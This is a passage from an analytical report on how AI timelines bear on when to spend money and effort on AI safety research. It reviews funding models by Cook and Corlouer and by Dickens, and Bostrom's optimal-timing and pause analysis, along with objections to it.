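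Two extra years and a larger field together raise the chance to 68%. The combined gain is greater than the sum of the separate gains because a larger field does more work in the extra years.

Faster growth would also cost about £12 billion more by year 8, since it would add about 78,000 researcher-years of work at the £150,000 each assumed earlier. The field may be unable to keep growing that fast because it is short of experienced supervisors. If growth fell back to 20% after two years, the chance of finishing would be 48%, slightly less than with a two-year delay.

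The next table repeats the comparison with three of the earlier difficulty distributions, which all have a median of about 100,000 researcher-years.

| Difficulty | No change | Two years later | Growth of 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform, 10,000 to 1,000,000 | 44% | 50% | 56% |
| Pareto, α = 0.30 | 40% | 46% | 55% |
| Log-normal, σ = 0.5 | 27% | 34% | 57% |

The delay adds about 6 points in every row, though the rows agree this closely partly by coincidence. Faster growth adds 30 points with the narrow log-normal, because it raises the work done by year 8 from 43,000 researcher-years to 121,000, past the point where most of the probability lies.

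### A model of what to spend and when

Money helps only once it has paid for something useful. Cook and Corlouer model a single funder who controls all the money set aside for AI risk. Each year, the funder spends some of it on research and some on influence over how companies develop AI, and invests the rest. Let M be the money left, R the stock of research and I the stock of influence, and let a and b be the yearly spending on research and influence. With Cook's best guesses filled in, the three stocks change at these rates:

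M′ = rM − a − b

R′ = a^0.3 − 0.03R

I′ = c × b^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25I.

The return on savings, r, starts at 20% a year and falls to 8.5%. The exponents of 0.3 and 0.2 on spending mean that each extra dollar buys less than the one before. Doubling the research produced in a year takes about ten times as much spending. Influence fades much faster than research and becomes more expensive as other groups compete for it, which the factor c represents. Cook guesses that a dollar bought 60% as much influence in 2022 as in 2015, and that it will eventually buy only 2% as much.

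The two stocks combine into preparedness, S:

S = (γR^ρ + (1 − γ)I^ρ)^(1/ρ).

Here γ is the weight on research, and ρ sets how easily research and influence can replace each other. If AGI arrives at time t, the chance of success is

Q(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀))),

a logistic curve that reaches 50% when preparedness equals S₀. A larger l makes the curve steeper. The funder chooses the spending schedule that gives the highest value of

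U = ∫ Q(t) p(t) e^(−dt) dt,

where p(t) is the timeline distribution. This is the sum over arrival dates in continuous form, with an added discount of d = 2% a year for other catastrophes that might make the work useless.

Cook and Corlouer define easy, medium and hard problems as having a 25%, 10% and 4% chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022. The table gives the best average spending rate from 2022 to 2030, as a share of the funder's capital each year. The figure in brackets is the percentage increase in U compared with spending a constant 4% a year.

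| Median AGI date | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% (+38%) | 30% (+39%) | 35% (+12%) |
| 2040 | 18% (+18%) | 12% (+15%) | 8% (+6%) |
| 2050 | 15% (+12%) | 10% (+12%) | 5% (+2%) |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were spending at most 3% a year. If AGI will probably arrive by 2030, a harder alignment problem calls for faster spending. If it will probably arrive around 2050, a harder problem calls for more saving, because the funder starts on the flat lower part of the success curve and needs much more money to reach the steep part.

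They also tested different amounts of starting money. U was 0.092 with $400 million, 0.317 with the $4 billion they assumed, and 0.668 with $40 billion. Each extra billion raised U by less as the total grew. The first $2 billion above the assumed amount raised it by 0.069, or about 0.035 per billion, while the next $34 billion raised it by about 0.008 per billion.

These values are discounted, so 0.668 does not mean a 67% chance of success. If AGI were certain to arrive in 18 years and certain to go well, U would be 0.70. The starting sum was a guess, at 15% of the money available to the effective altruism movement. More than half of that money was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed the month after Cook and Corlouer published. Their AGI arrival dates are also from 2022. The 2030 row now looks closest to many forecasts, but it describes a funder who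 still had eight years to spend the money.

When Cook later treated nearly all the inputs as uncertain, the best constant rate was 4% to 6% a year, and the best two-stage plan was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. These results come from few samples, but they suggest that the 35% in the table depends on a funder being sure that AGI is near and alignment is hard.

### What the model leaves out

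Users can set about 40 inputs, and Cook and Corlouer stress that the results follow from their own guesses. They think the model's biggest weakness, especially if AGI is decades away, is that it includes hardly any research the funder doesn't pay for. If universities and companies do a lot of safety research anyway, the funder's schedule matters less.

The model takes the arrival date as given, so in the model a funder who persuaded a government to slow AI development could only make success more likely at a given date. Cook and Corlouer expected such delays to have too little effect to matter much if AGI is near. In the illustrative case, though, a two-year delay helps almost as much as doubling the number of researchers.

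The computer program that searches for the best schedule may also fail to find it, so the gains in brackets are lower bounds within the model.

### The difficulty distribution inside the success curve

The logistic curve has thin tails when read as a probability distribution for the preparedness required. Its parameters for the three cases imply the following amounts of extra preparedness, in the model's arbitrary units.

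| Case | Chance in 2022 | Extra for 50% | Extra for 90% | Extra for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 5 | 16 | 28 |
| Medium | 10% | 22 | 44 | 68 |
| Hard | 4% | 64 | 108 | 155 |

In the medium case, raising the probability from 90% to 99% takes about as much extra preparedness as raising it from 10% to 50%. Anyone who uses this curve therefore assumes that alignment almost certainly does not need several times more preparedness than the median.

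Replacing S with its logarithm gives a power-law tail instead:

Q = 1 / (1 + (S₀/S)^k).

If preparedness in 2022 was 10 units (an invented figure) and this curve is fitted to the same 10% and 50% points as the medium case, reaching 90% would take 92 extra units instead of 44, and reaching 99% would take about 350 instead of 68. A large fortune would do less to make success nearly certain, but additional money would stay useful for longer.

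The lower part of the curve affects when a funder would do best to spend. With a Pareto distribution that starts at the work already done, the first additional work is the most likely to finish the job. The curve then has no steep middle part to save up for, so a funder would have less reason to wait, although earning interest on savings would still be a reason.

Diminishing returns make the logistic tail somewhat heavier when one measures it in dollars, but it remains thinner than any power law.

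Extra money helps less in the illustrative case, which has a much wider difficulty distribution. If ten times the yearly spending bought twice the research, as Cook's exponent implies, the chance of finishing in time would rise from 44% to 52%, a much smaller gain than the rise in U from 0.317 to 0.668. The two gains aren't strictly comparable, because Cook and Corlouer's funder also buys influence and earns interest on the extra money, but the steep success curve probably explains part of the difference.

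### Saving money and training people

In *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, Michael Dickens builds a simpler model whose two main quantities, the spending needed to make AGI safe and the date AGI arrives, are close to D and T. Each follows a log-normal distribution. Donors decide once a decade how much to spend on research and invest the rest. Everyone dies if AGI arrives before they have paid for enough research; otherwise, they can spend what is left on other good things.

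If the median arrival date for AGI is 2050, the best spending rate peaks at about 3% a year. If the median is ten years away, the best rate is 5% a year for the first decade, and if it is a century away, the donors should spend nothing for 50 years. The donors should therefore spend faster when AGI is expected sooner, as in Cook and Corlouer's model, but the rates here are far lower than in that model.

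One reason is that Dickens values leftover money, whereas Cook and Corlouer's funder has no other use for it. In an earlier draft that ignored leftover money, his donors spent much more each decade and sometimes spent everything. He also assumes that money turns into research instantly at any scale, so donors lose nothing by waiting and then spending a great deal at once. In reality, the field needs years to train people.

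When a reader asked about labour, which seemed scarcer than money, Dickens adapted the model to treat time spent on recruiting and training as an investment that returns 20% a year. With 1% of the required labour at the start and a median AGI arrival date of 2050, the best plan was to do nothing but build capacity until 2050 and then start research. He wasn't sure he had modelled this correctly. The plan would leave a 50% chance that AGI arrives before anyone has done any research.

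In Cook and Corlouer's second model, a team's capacity includes people, skills and trust as well as money. Capacity grows if left alone, and the team can also use it up on work that helps immediately but soon loses its value. If the median AGI date is 2030, the team should use up 5% to 10% of its capacity a year this way. If the median is later, it should use no more than about 3% a year until AGI is closer.

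In the illustrative case, training raises the chance of finishing only if it enlarges the field enough to make up for the research time lost. Suppose researchers spend half their time on training for the next two years, and this makes the field a quarter larger from then on than it would otherwise have been. The chance of finishing falls from 12% to 10% if AI arrives in three years and rises from 32% to 34% if it arrives in eight. The overall chance rises by only about one percentage point.

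### The value of knowing the date

The best action often depends on when AI arrives, so better forecasts could be worth paying for. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) compares a timeline distribution with a median of 2027 to one with a median of 2039. A funder who went from near certainty in the later dates to near certainty in the earlier ones could raise U by 40% by changing the spending schedule. Correcting the opposite mistake raised it by 20%. However, Cook's list of results suggests that wrongly expecting AGI soon is the worse mistake, so it isn't clear which one a funder should worry about more.

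A funder whose confidence in the earlier dates changed by less than 10 percentage points had almost nothing to gain from a new spending schedule. Cook also found that the largest gains from correcting a forecast were about the same size as the gain from replacing actual spending rates with the best ones.

In the illustrative case, knowing the date is worth even less. Suppose a government must choose between delaying AI by two years and paying for 50% growth. Without knowing the arrival date, it should choose growth, which gives a 56% chance that the research finishes in time. If it knew the date, it would choose the delay when AI was three years away, which would raise the overall chance only to 57%.

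### When waiting costs lives

So far, this report has treated the researchers' pay as the only downside of delay. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) also counts the people who would die while waiting. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, that a safe superintelligence would cure ageing and raise this to about 1,400 years, and that a launch that goes wrong would kill everyone. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching now gives people a longer expected life as long as the chance of it going wrong is below 97%.

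If they can wait, safety research lowers the risk by a constant fraction each year. A launch after t years has a risk of p₀e^(−rt), where p₀ is the risk today and r is the continuous rate of safety progress. The best time to launch is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

where m₀ = 1/40 is the yearly death rate before a launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 is the rate after a successful one. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time is now.

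| Yearly fall in risk | Risk today 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Now | Now | Now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary, while very slow progress makes waiting pointless unless the risk is high. The best wait also depends on how people value their later years. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the best wait grows from 8 months to 2.6 years if people value each future year 3% less than the one before. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, it is best to launch now.

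With the Pareto difficulty used above (α = 0.30) and 20% growth, the chance that the research is unfinished also falls by a constant fraction, about 5.3% a year. The right delay depends heavily on how likely it is that launching before the research is finished would kill everyone. If this were certain, Bostrom's formula would give a wait of about 22 years, when the risk would still be 30%. If the chance were only 50%, the wait would be about 9 years.

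### A short pause near the end

Researchers may learn much more once they can study the system they have to make safe. Bostrom therefore models safety progress as speeding up when AGI first becomes possible. In most of his scenarios, risk falls by 5% or 10% a year until then. After that, it falls at 70% a year for about four months and at 25% a year for another year, before progress slows again.

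With these rates, a pause of 1.3 years after AGI becomes possible cuts the risk by 48%. At the earlier rate of 5% a year, the same pause would cut it by only 6%. If AGI is five years away, a risk of 50% today falls to 39% by the time AGI is possible and to 20% after the pause. Bostrom finds that 1.3 years is the best length for a pause in this case, and that a pause of a few months to a few years is best in many other scenarios.

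He summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If people could also choose when AGI becomes possible, he would often favour an earlier date, because they could then study the real system and fewer people would die during the wait. In the illustrative case, by contrast, an earlier arrival always lowers the chance of finishing, because each researcher-year counts the same whenever it happens.

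The burst of progress is an assumption, which requires that developers can safely keep and study a system that might be dangerous, and that they use the pause to make it safer. Bostrom also models tests that reveal something about the risk, so that developers launch early after good results and wait after bad ones. In the example where AGI is five years away, but with the initial risk unknown, the tests lengthened the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and reduced the average risk from 20% to 17%.

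A pause of more than a year would probably need an agreement between rivals. Bostrom thinks the least harmful kind of pause is one where a leading company gives up its head start, but he puts the current lead at only a few months. A government ban could last longer, but it might push development into military projects or other countries. If computing hardware kept improving during a pause, AI might also advance dangerously fast once the pause ended.

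### Objections to Bostrom's model

Most objections concern whose interests count. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers only the length and quality of the lives of people alive today. In the online discussion of the paper, Jan Kulveit pointed out that existing people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Another commenter said the paper states some of its conclusions without repeating that they depend on this narrow view. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse it as a complete view and that he was examining one part of a complicated ethical question.

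One reader tested how much the assumption matters by rerunning the model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the best wait rose from 8 months to 11 years. By the formula above, this lowers the risk at launch from about 19% to 6%, and people would still expect to live about 1,000 years. So even people who care mostly about themselves might prefer a long delay, because they would lose little by waiting a few more years compared with the lifespan they hope to gain.

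Others objected that people might live much longer without superintelligence, because medical research could slow ageing, or better methods of freezing people after death might allow a later technology to revive them. Bostrom's paper considers a large fall in death rates before launch, which lengthens the best pause, but gives no probability for it. Bostrom agreed that progress in either field would be a reason to wait longer, but noted that work on ageing had been slow so far and that few people choose to be frozen.

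Another reader said that a small group might use an obedient AI to dominate everyone else forever, which would be worse than death. More alignment research might not prevent this, because an AI that reliably did what the group intended would count as aligned.
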